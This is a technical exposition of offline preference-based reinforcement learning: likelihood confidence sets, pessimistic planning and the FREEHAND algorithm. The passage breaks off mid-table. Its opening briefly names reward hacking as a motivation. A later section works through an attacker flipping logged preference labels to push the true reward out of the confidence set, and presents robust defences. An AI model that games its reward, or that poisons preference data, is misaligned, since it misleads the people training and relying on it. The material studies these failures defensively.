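# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning with general function classes and trajectory comparisons

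## What problem does the learner face?

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a sequence of actions that change its surroundings, and it learns to collect as much reward as possible. In the standard problem, the agent receives a numerical reward after every action. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead looks at two complete runs of behaviour and marks the better one, and the algorithm has to infer from many such marks what the person values. In the offline version, the marks already exist in a fixed log, and the algorithm must produce its policy, meaning its rule for acting, without running anything in the environment or asking for another judgement.

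Both restrictions have practical reasons. Chen, Zhong and colleagues note in *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) that driving, health care and robotics often have no available reward function. A badly designed one can lead to reward hacking, where the agent scores well by doing things its designers didn't want. It is much easier for a person to pick the better of two runs than to design a reward function. Collecting these judgements is still slow and expensive, and Zhan, Uehara and colleagues give this as the reason for learning from existing judgements in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

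### Episodes, policies and the log

Suppose a company's self-driving cars bring people home from work. The theory treats each drive as one episode of a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions with a fixed number $H$ of steps. At step $h$ the car is in a state $s_h$ (its position and speed, the traffic around it) and takes an action $a_h$ (brake, turn, change lane). The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. These probabilities are called the transition model, or dynamics. A trajectory $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$ is the full sequence of states and actions in one drive, and a policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action at each step.

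A true but hidden reward function $r^\star$ assigns every trajectory a number between 0 and some maximum $r_{\max}$. Because the same policy can produce many different drives, depending on traffic, the theory scores a policy by its expected reward, the average over the drives it would produce:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[r^\star(\tau)\right].$$

The log consists of $N$ labelled pairs, $\{(\tau^{n,0}, \tau^{n,1}, o^n)\}_{n=1}^{N}$. In the setting of Zhan and colleagues, the two drives in each pair come independently from two fixed distributions, for instance from two older versions of the driving software. Passengers look at recordings of both, and the label $o^n$ is 1 if they prefer the second drive and 0 if they prefer the first. The log contains no rewards. The learner must use it to find a policy $\widehat{\pi}$ whose expected reward is at most some small $\epsilon$ below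 that of a target policy. This gap, $J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\widehat{\pi})$, is called the suboptimality. The target may be the best policy or a more modest one, such as that of a careful human driver whose drives fill much of the log.

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. A person's rating of a whole trajectory may not have that form. Suppose passengers barely mind one hard brake during a drive but rate the drive very badly after a second. No fixed penalty per brake can reproduce these ratings, because the second brake lowers the rating far more than the first. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, list other cases in which only the overall outcome is recorded: whether a patient recovered, whether a checker accepted a proof, or whether a task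 eventually succeeded. They also study an "all-success" objective, in which each stage scores 0 or 1 and the trajectory's score is the product of the stage scores, so a single failure reduces it to 0.

When the reward depends on the whole trajectory and is not a sum over steps, the best policy may need to remember earlier steps. For example, a car that has already braked hard once should keep a long distance for the rest of the drive, while a car that hasn't can use the faster lane. Position, speed and traffic may be identical in the two cases, so a Markovian policy, which acts on the current state alone, cannot treat them differently. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues let the learner search among all history-dependent policies. When the reward is a sum over steps, some Markovian policy is always optimal. Some other rewards don't require memory either. Under the all-success objective,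 a policy can always act as if every earlier stage had succeeded, because its actions make no difference if one has failed. A designer could also add the number of hard brakes to the state, but only if they know beforehand which parts of the past the passengers care about.

### From rewards to choices

To learn anything about $r^\star$ from the labels, the learner needs a model of how people choose. The usual one makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference in reward:

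$$P(\text{second preferred}) = \Phi\big(r^\star(\tau^{1}) - r^\star(\tau^{0})\big).$$

The link function $\Phi$ increases from 0 to 1. The most common choice is the sigmoid, $\Phi(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which gives the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Under the sigmoid, two equally good drives are each preferred half the time, a drive whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred in 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred in 95%. People make mistakes in this model, but less often as the reward gap widens.

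Suppose a very small log covers three drives, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Passengers preferred $x$ to $y$ in 73 of 100 comparisons, and $z$ to $y$ in the only comparison of that pair. Nobody compared $x$ with $z$. Under the sigmoid, the reward gap between $x$ and $y$ that best fits the votes is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1.

The 100 votes can reveal only that gap between the rewards of $x$ and $y$. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as rewards of 6 and 5, because the added constant cancels in the difference. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, because adding it to every trajectory's reward changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. The votes do constrain the size of the gap, because doubling all rewards would predict about 88 votes for $x$ instead of 73. The constant matters when reasoning about the worst reward that $z$ might have, because that reward can be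 bounded only relative to a baseline. Offline algorithms for comparisons therefore measure every policy against a reference distribution, a known distribution over trajectories.

The learner must also choose which reward functions to consider. This reward class might contain all linear functions of a few features (minutes on the road, number of hard brakes) or all functions that a neural network can represent. The guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true reward. The assumption fails if passengers penalize the second hard brake more than the first but the class contains only sums of per-step rewards, and more data may not fix the resulting error. A richer class makes realizability more plausible but requires more data.

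The choice model makes a substantial assumption, that one reward function underlies all the votes, so it treats real disagreement between passengers as noise. It also rules out cycles in which majorities prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, because no reward function can rank $x$ above $y$, $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$. Chen and colleagues directly estimate the probability of preferring one trajectory to another, without a reward function, and require only that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. The first offline results all use a reward function.

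### A drive that looks best because hardly anyone tested it

In every episode, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues runs two policies and receives one bit indicating which trajectory the person preferred. It keeps a set of policies that could still be near-optimal and chooses the pair from that set that it is most uncertain about. If such an algorithm starts with too high an estimate for $z$, it will drive $z$ again, collect more votes, and correct the estimate. A learner with a fixed log cannot collect more votes, and Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, stress that the learner often has no control over what the log covers. Their examples are health records and recordings of human driving, which are plentiful but were not collected with the learner's question in mind.

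The obvious method is to find the reward function that makes the recorded votes most probable (maximum likelihood), then choose the policy with the highest expected reward under it. On the small log this method picks $z$, which won its only comparison. Because the sigmoid approaches 1 only as the gap grows without limit, the best fit places $z$ as far above $y$ as the reward class permits. But a single vote is weak evidence, since passengers would still prefer $z$ 27% of the time if it were one unit worse than $y$. The evidence for $x$ is much stronger, since two equally good drives would produce 73 or more votes for $x$ in fewer than one log in a hundred thousand.

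This example reflects a general mechanism that Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. They explain it for a single decision with directly observed, noisy rewards. The average of an action's observed rewards is correct in expectation, but its variance is one over the number of times the log contains the action. If all actions are equally good, the highest average tends to belong to an action that the log contains only once or twice, so a learner that picks the highest average tends to pick an action whose rewards were overestimated by chance. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that the harm can persist in large logs. For any log of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which about nine tenths of the records contain the best action, yet picking the highest average still loses almost 0.3 in expectation,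 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a similar failure for comparisons. Their problem has one decision and four actions, with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The log compares the two bad actions $n-1$ times and the worst action with the third once. The worst action wins that single comparison with probability above 0.26. When it does, the fitted reward ranks both bad actions above the two good ones, and the greedy learner loses at least 1 unit of reward. Its expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes, because the extra comparisons are all between the two bad actions. On the same log, the loss of their pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The best action never appears in the log, but it differs from the third only in the feature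 that separates the two bad actions, and the $n-1$ comparisons between those two measure that feature's effect.

*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) reports experiments that score policies during training with both the reward model fitted to the comparisons and the true reward. Under plain two-step learning, which fits a reward and then optimises a policy against it, the two scores moved in opposite directions in several cases. The same happened with a variant that adds a KL penalty for straying from a reference policy. When the paper's method restricted the policy to actions that the data support, the scores moved together in the examples the paper presents.

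The standard remedy is pessimism, which means evaluating each policy under the least favourable model consistent with the data and choosing the policy with the best worst case. With observed rewards and a single decision, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from each action's average reward. The penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so an action seen once carries ten times the penalty of an action seen a hundred times. Jin and colleagues point out that this penalty is the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign flipped. The bonus encourages an online learner to try actions it knows little about, whereas the penalty discourages an offline learner from choosing them, because it cannot try them to learn more. With comparisons, the models consistent with the data are the reward functions that fit the log nearly as well as the best fit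 does. Some of these give $z$ a reward well below that of $y$, but all of them rank $x$ above $y$, so the pessimistic choice is $x$.

The pessimistic learner may choose wrongly, because $z$ could be the best of the three drives and nothing in the log would reveal it. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that too much pessimism can do as much damage as too little by ruling out good policies. The right amount also depends on who produced the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues observe that with no penalty the learner takes the action with the highest average, and with an enormous one it takes the most frequent action. Copying the most frequent action has an error that falls exponentially with the number of records if the best action makes up more than half the log, but it can fail completely if the share is smaller. They prove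 that no single setting of the penalty is optimal in both situations. Pessimism does provide a performance guarantee relative to any target policy that the log covers well, whether or not that policy is optimal.

### Where the theory comes from

This problem combines preference-based reinforcement learning with offline reinforcement learning. Wirth and colleagues surveyed the preference-based work in 2017, and Christiano and colleagues applied trajectory comparisons to games and simulated robots the same year. Theory for the online setting followed. According to Chen and colleagues, Novoseller and colleagues gave an asymptotic guarantee in 2020, Xu and colleagues gave a finite-time one the same year, and Pacchiano and colleagues treated linear preference models in 2021, all with data requirements that grow with the number of states and actions. Chen and colleagues removed that dependence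 in 2022 by using general function classes, and the regret of their algorithm, its total shortfall over $K$ episodes, grows only as $\sqrt{K}$. Separately, Jin, Rashidinejad, Xie and their colleagues analyzed pessimism for offline learning from observed rewards in papers from 2020 and 2021. The two lines came together in 2023, when Zhu and colleagues proved the first offline guarantees for comparisons, with rewards linear in known features. Zhan and colleagues extended these guarantees the same year to general reward classes, rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, and unknown dynamics.

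## How do logged comparisons yield a set of plausible rewards?

A pessimistic learner needs a rule for deciding which rewards are plausible given the logged preferences. Zhan and colleagues base that rule on the likelihood, the probability that a candidate reward assigns to the logged labels. Their algorithm, FREEHAND (short for "offline reinforcement learning with human feedback"), has an estimation half and a planning half. The estimation half builds a set of plausible rewards using only the log, a reward class and a link function, and the planning half chooses a policy.

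### The likelihood confidence set

The choice model turns every candidate reward $r$ in the class $\mathcal{G}$ into a prediction $P_r$, which gives the label 1 the probability $\Phi\big(r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0)\big)$. The log-likelihood of $r$ adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that it gave to the labels people actually chose:

$$L(r) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_r(o^n \mid \tau^{n,0},\tau^{n,1}).$$

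FREEHAND finds the reward $\widehat r$ with the highest log-likelihood, which is the maximum likelihood estimate, and then keeps every reward that comes close to it:

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \{\, r \in \mathcal{G} : L(r) \ge L(\widehat r) - \zeta \,\}.$$

When the slack $\zeta$ is zero, only the best-fitting rewards remain. In *Optimistic MLE* (2022), an online learner uses the same construction for the opposite purpose, exploring by picking the most favourable model in the set.

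Drive $x$ won 73 of its 100 comparisons with drive $y$. Suppose the reward class allows only three values for the reward of $x$ minus that of $y$.

| Candidate difference | Predicted share of votes for $x$ | Log-likelihood of the 100 votes | Shortfall from the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −69.3 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | −60.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 73% | −58.3 | 0 |

With three candidates and a 5% risk of losing the true one, a sufficient slack is $\log(3/0.05)$, or about 4.1. With this slack, the difference 0 is ruled out while 0.5 and 1 remain. More votes would narrow the set. If $x$ kept winning 73% of the time, the shortfall for the difference 0.5 would grow by about 0.026 per vote and pass 4.1 after about 160 votes. The slack would stay the same because it depends on the number of candidates and the accepted risk.

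The single vote for $z$ over $y$ rules out much less. A reward that puts $z$ four units below $y$ gives that vote a probability of 1.8%, so its log-likelihood is −4.0. No reward can score above 0 on the vote, so this one trails any other by at most 4.0 there. That is within the slack, so the reward stays in the set if the class allows so large a gap. But the slack applies to the whole log, so a reward that already fits the votes on $x$ and $y$ badly can't also place $z$ that far down.

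### Why the true reward stays in the set

Pessimism protects the learner only if the set contains the true reward $r^\star$. By definition, it does when the best-fitting reward fits the logged comparisons better than $r^\star$ by at most $\zeta$. The best-fitting reward usually fits somewhat better than $r^\star$ because it also fits noise in the data, and the proof bounds this gap.

Start with one fixed candidate $r$ and one comparison, and consider the likelihood ratio $P_r(o)/P_{r^\star}(o)$. If people really choose according to $P_{r^\star}$, the average of this ratio is

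$$\sum_{o\in\{0,1\}} P_{r^\star}(o)\,\frac{P_r(o)}{P_{r^\star}(o)} = \sum_{o\in\{0,1\}} P_r(o) = 1.$$

Suppose the true difference between $x$ and $y$ is 1 and the candidate difference is 0. A vote for $x$ has probability 73% and gives a ratio of 0.68, while a vote for $y$ has probability 27% and gives 1.86, so the average ratio is 1. The ratio for the whole log is the product of the $N$ single ratios. Because the comparisons are independent, its average is also 1.

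By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average 1 exceeds $1/\delta'$ with probability at most $\delta'$. Applying this to the likelihood ratio between a fixed candidate and the true reward, and taking logarithms, shows that the candidate's log-likelihood exceeds the true reward's by more than $\log(1/\delta')$ with probability at most $\delta'$.

The learner picks $\widehat r$ after seeing the votes, so a bound for one fixed candidate isn't enough. A union bound covers every candidate by adding up their failure probabilities. With three candidates and $\delta' = \delta/3$, the probability that any candidate's log-likelihood exceeds that of $r^\star$ by more than $\log(3/\delta)$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the log-likelihood of $\widehat r$ exceeds that of $r^\star$ by at most $\log(3/\delta)$, and $r^\star$ stays in the set.

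Most useful classes, such as all linear functions of a few features, contain infinitely many rewards, and adding up infinitely many failure probabilities gives no bound. But many of these rewards make nearly the same predictions, so the proof can group them. An $\epsilon$-bracket is a pair of functions $g^1 \le g^2$ that each assign a number to each label for every pair of trajectories. For every pair of trajectories, the gaps between $g^1$ and $g^2$ on the two labels must add up to at most $\epsilon$. A reward lies in the bracket if its predictions always fall between $g^1$ and $g^2$. The bracketing number $\mathcal{N}(\epsilon)$ is the smallest number of $\epsilon$-brackets that together contain every reward in the class.

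For a single pair of drives, one bracket could hold all rewards under which $x$ gets between 60% and 62% of the votes. Its lower function assigns 0.60 to a vote for $x$ and 0.38 to a vote for $y$, and its upper function assigns 0.62 and 0.40. The upper values sum to 1.02, so they don't form a probability distribution. In general, the upper values sum to at most $1+\epsilon$.

The proof then runs as before, with the upper functions in place of the candidates. The average ratio for one comparison is now at most $1+\epsilon$. Zhan and colleagues set $\epsilon = 1/N$, so the average for the whole log is at most $(1+1/N)^N$, which is below $e \approx 2.72$. Wider brackets would ruin this step. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 100 comparisons, the bound would be $1.1^{100}$, or almost 14,000. Markov's inequality and a union bound over the $\mathcal{N}(1/N)$ upper functions show that, with probability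 at least $1-\delta$, none of them beats the truth by more than $1 + \log(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta)$. Every reward in the class assigns the recorded labels no more probability than its upper function does, so the limit holds for every reward, including $\widehat r$. This is why Zhan and colleagues choose the slack

$$\zeta = c\,\log\frac{\mathcal{N}(1/N)}{\delta},$$

where $c$ is a universal constant. A richer class has a larger bracketing number and therefore needs a larger slack.

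Statisticians have long used this argument. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) contains a version for learners that choose each new policy based on earlier episodes. Its proof takes the average one episode at a time, conditional on everything before it, and each new factor is still about 1. The same step would keep the true reward in the set even if someone had chosen later pairs in the log after seeing earlier votes.

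### Every reward in the set predicts the votes well

The learner also needs a guarantee that the set excludes rewards far from the truth, because a set containing the whole class would also contain the true reward. This guarantee can come from the average of the square root of the likelihood ratio, but not from the average of the ratio itself, which equals 1 for good and bad candidates alike.

For one pair of trajectories, the average of the square root is

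$$b_r = \sum_{o} \sqrt{P_r(o)\,P_{r^\star}(o)}.$$

This number equals 1 when $r$ and $r^\star$ make the same prediction, and it is smaller otherwise. For a true difference of 1 and a candidate of 0 it is 0.971. That looks close to 1, but after 100 comparisons the average square root has fallen to about 0.05. Let $\bar b_r$ be the average of $b_r$ over the pairs that the log's source produces. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta'$,

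$$N(1-\bar b_r) \le \tfrac12\big[L(r^\star)-L(r)\big] + \log(1/\delta').$$

For any $r$ in the confidence set the bracket on the right is at most $\zeta$, because $L(r^\star)$ can't exceed $L(\widehat r)$ and $L(r)$ is at most $\zeta$ below $L(\widehat r)$. So $1-\bar b_r$ shrinks in proportion to $\zeta/N$. The squared difference between two predicted probabilities is at most $2(1-b_r)$, and a union bound over brackets extends the result to the whole class. With high probability, every reward in the set therefore satisfies

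$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P_r(o=1)-P_{r^\star}(o=1)\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{C\log(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}$$

for some constant $C$, where the average runs over pairs drawn as the logged pairs were.

The planning half needs rewards rather than vote shares, so the next step inverts the link function. If two reward differences $u$ and $v$ give predictions $\Phi(u)$ and $\Phi(v)$, the mean value theorem says that $\Phi(u)-\Phi(v)$ equals $u-v$ times the slope of $\Phi$ at some point between them. Dividing by the smallest slope on the range of possible differences turns an error in predictions into an error in rewards. The link constant $\kappa$ is one over that smallest slope, so

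$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\big(r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0)\big)-\big(r^\star(\tau^1)-r^\star(\tau^0)\big)\big|^2\Big] \le \frac{C\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}.$$

The sigmoid's slope is 0.20 at a reward difference of 1 and 0.045 at a difference of 3. An error of one percentage point in the predicted vote share therefore corresponds to an error in the reward difference of about 0.05 when the difference is 1 and 0.22 when it is 3. When one drive is much better than the other, nearly everyone votes for it, so it is hard to tell from the votes how large the gap is. A wide range of rewards therefore makes $\kappa$ large, which raises the number of comparisons needed.

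The bound applies to the average error over pairs that the log's source produces, so it places almost no limit on how wrong a reward can be about pairs that the source rarely or never produces, such as $x$ against $z$. Whether such errors matter depends on the policy under evaluation.

### The ellipsoid for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues build their set differently. They assume that the reward is linear, $r_\theta = \langle\theta,\phi\rangle$, with a known vector $\phi$ of $d$ features and an unknown vector $\theta$ of weights. They prove that the maximum likelihood estimate $\widehat\theta$ satisfies

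$$(\widehat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top \Sigma_{\mathcal D}\,(\widehat\theta-\theta^\star) \le C^2\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ averages, over the log, the products of the feature differences between the two compared options. All weight vectors that satisfy the inequality in place of $\theta^\star$ form an ellipsoid around $\widehat\theta$. If the compared drives differed a lot in the number of hard brakes but hardly at all in duration, the ellipsoid would be narrow in the direction of the brake weight and long in the direction of the duration weight.

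With plenty of data and a linear reward, the likelihood-based set and the ellipsoid nearly agree. If the difference between $x$ and $y$ can take any value, a slack of 4.1 keeps values from 0.38 to 1.68. The one-dimensional ellipsoid, which replaces the log-likelihood with a parabola around its peak, runs from 0.35 to 1.64. With one vote on $z$, the log-likelihood has no peak, so the parabola is a poor substitute. The vote is evidence against very low values of $z$ but not against high ones, and an ellipsoid can't represent this asymmetry because it is symmetric around the estimate.

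The more important advantage of the likelihood set is its generality. The learner only needs to compute the log-likelihood of a candidate reward, so the same definition works for linear functions and neural networks, whereas the ellipsoid requires a fixed list of features. In the linear case, Zhan and colleagues recover the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. With linear rewards and the sigmoid, the likelihood set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. This makes it much easier to search for the worst reward in the set. The set is not guaranteed to be convex when the rewards are neural networks.

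Some logs contain rankings of $K$ options instead of pairs. Zhu and colleagues analyse these under the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks the best option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the next best from the rest in the same way. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI split each human ranking into all its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fitted them as if they were independent. They are not, so the product of their probabilities isn't the probability of the ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove that both approaches reach an error of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$, but that fitting the full ranking has smaller variance in large samples.

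### When people do not choose as the model assumes

The proof that the true reward $r^\star$ stays in the set requires people to choose $o$ with probability $P_{r^\star}(o)$, so that this probability cancels the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If they choose $o$ with a different probability $Q(o)$, the average ratio for one comparison is $\sum_o Q(o)P_r(o)/P_{r^\star}(o)$, which can exceed 1, and the average of the product of $N$ such ratios can grow exponentially in $N$.

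Suppose $x$ is better than $y$ by 1, but passengers pick $x$ 90% of the time instead of the 73% that the sigmoid predicts. The likelihood ratio of a candidate difference of 2 to the true difference then averages 1.13 per vote, so its expected value over 100 votes is more than 100,000. If $x$ wins 90 of the 100 votes, the true difference has a log-likelihood 8.6 lower than the candidate's, so a slack of 4.1 rejects the true difference.

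A misspecified link may do no harm. If passengers are more decisive than assumed, so that the real link is a sigmoid in twice the reward difference, every estimated difference will be twice its true size. Doubling all rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the learner loses nothing as long as the class contains the doubled reward. The harm comes from links that distort some differences more than others.

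Suppose that passengers follow the sigmoid in 80% of comparisons and press a button at random in the other 20%. Three drives have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2.2, and the log compares each of the two better drives with the worst. The middle drive wins 68% of its comparisons and the best wins 82%, so a learner that assumes every vote follows the sigmoid estimates their advantages over the worst drive at 0.78 and 1.52. A policy that produces the best and worst drives half the time each has a true expected reward of 1.1, which is better than the 1 from always producing the middle drive, but the learner estimates 0.76 for the mixed policy and 0.78 for the other. More votes don't correct this, because the set of plausible rewards shrinks around the wrong values.

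Disagreement between passengers causes a similar error. Suppose 70% of passengers find $x$ better than $y$ by 1, while 30% find $y$ better by 3. Averaged over passengers, $y$ is ahead by 0.2, but $x$ wins 52.6% of the votes, and the fitted reward puts $x$ ahead by 0.1. The sigmoid flattens out at large differences, so the strength of the minority's preference has little effect on the vote. The theory doesn't determine which ranking is right, because there is no single $r^\star$ in this case. With one pair, the fit looks perfect because some reward difference always reproduces the observed share. The problem can be detected only with several pairs, when no single reward function reproduces all the shares.

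When passengers disagree, the number of comparisons can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. The proof multiplies average ratios across votes, a step that relies on the votes being independent. If ten passengers with stable tastes each cast a hundred votes, the log holds a thousand votes but only ten independent opinions about what passengers in general prefer, so a slack calculated for a thousand independent votes is too small.

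### Corrupted records

Someone may also have tampered with the log. In the three-candidate example, suppose the true difference is 1 and an attacker changes 14 of the 73 votes for $x$ into votes for $y$. The log-likelihood of the true difference is then 4.4 below that of the candidate 0.5. This gap exceeds the slack of 4.1, so the true difference drops out of the set. In a log of 1,000 votes with the same winning share, the attacker has to change 60 votes, which is 6% of the log instead of 14%. A larger log can be corrupted by changing a smaller fraction of its records, because a fixed fraction of bad records shifts the log-likelihoods in proportion to $N$, while the slack hardly grows.

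*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban et al., 2024) gives the first guarantees for this situation. In its model, an attacker inspects the log and can arbitrarily change the labels and trajectories in up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records. Its estimator, trimmed maximum likelihood, maximizes the likelihood jointly over the reward and the choice of $(1-\varepsilon)N$ records to keep. Exact search over subsets is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the records that fit the current reward best and refitting the reward to those records, until the likelihood stops improving by more than $\varepsilon^2$. If trajectories as well as labels may be corrupted, the algorithm first rescales the features with a robust estimate of their covariance and filters out outliers.

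They then enlarge the confidence set. It keeps every weight vector whose average log-likelihood per record is within

$$6\varepsilon H\sqrt d + \frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{HN}{\delta}$$

of the trimmed estimate, for $H$ steps and $d$ features. The second term is the familiar statistical error, which vanishes as the log grows. The first doesn't depend on $N$, so no amount of data can shrink the set to a point. It can also be very large. With 20 steps, 10 features and 1% of the records corrupted, it comes to 3.8 per record. A reward that rates all trajectories equally has a log-likelihood of −0.69 per record, and no reward can score above 0, so a slack of that size can't even exclude complete indifference. In this example the corrupted fraction would have to fall below 0.2% before the set could. The figure is a worst case over all attacks, and a practitioner would probably choose a smaller slack,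 but the proof wouldn't cover that choice.

The final policy's suboptimality depends on how well the log covers the features. If the comparisons vary in every feature direction, the bound on suboptimality is nearly proportional to the corruption level $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. If they vary only in the directions that matter for the target policy, the bound grows as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ reduces it by only 16%. Under a related condition on the target policy's average features, Mandal and colleagues improve the rate to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ reduces the bound by 29%. These rates assume a log large enough for the corruption term to dominate.

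The results hold for a narrower setting than FREEHAND's. Mandal and colleagues assume the sigmoid link, rewards that are sums over steps, and both rewards and transitions that are linear in known features. Their algorithms take $\varepsilon$ as an input. Part of the proof requires the best achievable reward to be convex in the weights, which fails for non-convex reward classes. They leave general function classes and rewards over whole trajectories as open problems. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies the multi-agent case.

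### A reward set without a choice model

A learner can also drop the choice model. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues) turns each comparison into a constraint on the rewards. If a person preferred one trajectory to another, the loser's reward may exceed the winner's by at most a tolerance $\epsilon_r$. The feasible set contains all rewards between −1 and 1 per step that satisfy every constraint. The constraints are linear, so standard linear programming can search the set. Expert demonstrations add further linear constraints, so the two kinds of data combine easily.

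Their main argument for the method is an example with three options in which people never make mistakes. Everyone prefers the third option to the second and the second to the first. The log mostly contains comparisons of the first with the second, has some of the second with the third, and has none of the first with the third. The reward class limits the overall size of the three rewards. Like the single vote for $z$, votes without mistakes push the maximum likelihood estimate to the limit of the class, and the estimate uses most of the permitted size to separate the pair with the most votes. Once comparisons of the first pair outnumber those of the second by more than $2e^3$ (about 40) to 1, the estimate ranks the second option above the third, although the third won every comparison between them. Pessimism based on the feature covariance, as in the ellipsoid, also chooses the second option,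 because it penalises the rarely compared third option more heavily. This calculation depends only on the proportions of the comparisons, so a larger log doesn't correct the error.

The linear constraints avoid the error because a single win for the third option requires its reward to be at least the second's minus the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, though, the constraints still allow ties, including a reward of zero for everything. Singling out the best option requires a negative tolerance, which forces every winner to lead by some margin.

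The method has the opposite weakness when people do make mistakes. The 73 votes for $x$ require $y$'s reward to exceed $x$'s by at most $\epsilon_r$, and the 27 votes for $y$ require the reverse. Together they imply only that the two rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_r$, and a split of 50 to 50 or 99 to 1 would give the same constraint. With zero tolerance, the only difference left is 0, the one value that the likelihood set excluded. Kim and colleagues recognise that conflicting votes can leave only degenerate rewards, and they suggest starting with a large tolerance and reducing it until the set becomes trivial or empty. But no tolerance can recover the strength of a majority, because repeated votes for the same option add no new constraints.

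Their guarantee is also weaker, because it doesn't bound the resulting policy's expected reward. It only bounds how often a reward in the set violates the tolerance on a new comparison. For 100 comparisons and a 5% risk of failure, the bound on this violation rate is 12%. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to differ from its expected value, to a single reward as if it had been fixed before the votes were collected. But the learner picks the reward because it satisfies those votes, so a complete proof would need a union bound over the class. The bound on the violation rate would then depend on the size of the class, as the slack does in FREEHAND.

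In simulations with 10 states and 2 actions, the linear program's error fell faster than the pessimistic likelihood method's as the number of comparisons grew. Kim and colleagues simulated a rater who never errs, which guaranteed that the linear program's constraints never conflicted and that the likelihood method's sigmoid link was wrong. The results show that a wrong link can hurt the likelihood method, but they don't show how well the linear program would work with raters who contradict each other.

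## How does planning for the worst plausible reward protect the policy?

The rewards in the confidence set $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})$ can disagree about which policy is best. FREEHAND's planning half applies pessimism to this set. Assume for now that the learner knows the dynamics, so it can compute the expected reward $J(\pi; r)$ of any policy under any candidate reward. Zhan and colleagues then choose

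$$\widehat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}\Big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big),$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference distribution and the maximum runs over all history-dependent policies. The quantity in brackets is the policy's lead over the reference under the reward $r$, written $D_r(\pi)$ below. The minimum finds a policy's smallest plausible lead, and the maximum finds the policy for which that smallest lead is largest. Solving the problem exactly is computationally hard in general, but the small log of three drives is simple enough to solve by hand.

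### The rule on the small log

Suppose the learner can reproduce each of the drives $x$, $y$ and $z$ exactly, and the reference always produces $y$. The reward of $y$ is fixed at 0, the rewards of $x$ and $z$ can each take any value between −2 and 2, and the slack is 4.

| Drive | Votes won against $y$ | Lead under the best fit | Smallest plausible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 73 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
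| $y$ | none needed | 0 | 0 |
| $z$ | 1 of 1 | 2 | −2 |

The greedy learner again picks $z$, which the best fit puts at the top of its range. But moving $z$ from 2 to −2 lowers the log-likelihood by only 2, well within the slack. The hundred votes on $x$ restrict it much more, so $x$ can fall only to 0.38 within the same slack. The pessimistic learner therefore picks $x$. If $x$ is truly worth 1 and $z$ is worth 2, the pessimistic choice earns 1 less than the greedy one. If $z$ is worth −2, it earns 3 more.

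A learner that can randomise does slightly better. The reward that puts $x$ at 0.38 uses the entire slack on the votes for $x$, so $z$ stays at 2, and occasionally driving $z$ raises the score under that reward. The exact solution drives $x$ about 97% of the time and $z$ about 3%, and its smallest lead is 0.41 instead of 0.38. A larger share of $z$ would lower the score, because the minimisation would then use slack to lower $z$ instead.

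### Why the rule subtracts a reference

Because votes constrain only differences in reward, the set can contain rewards at very different overall levels, such as these two:

| Reward | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Lead of $x$ over $y$ | Lead of $z$ over $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_a$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $r_b$ | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

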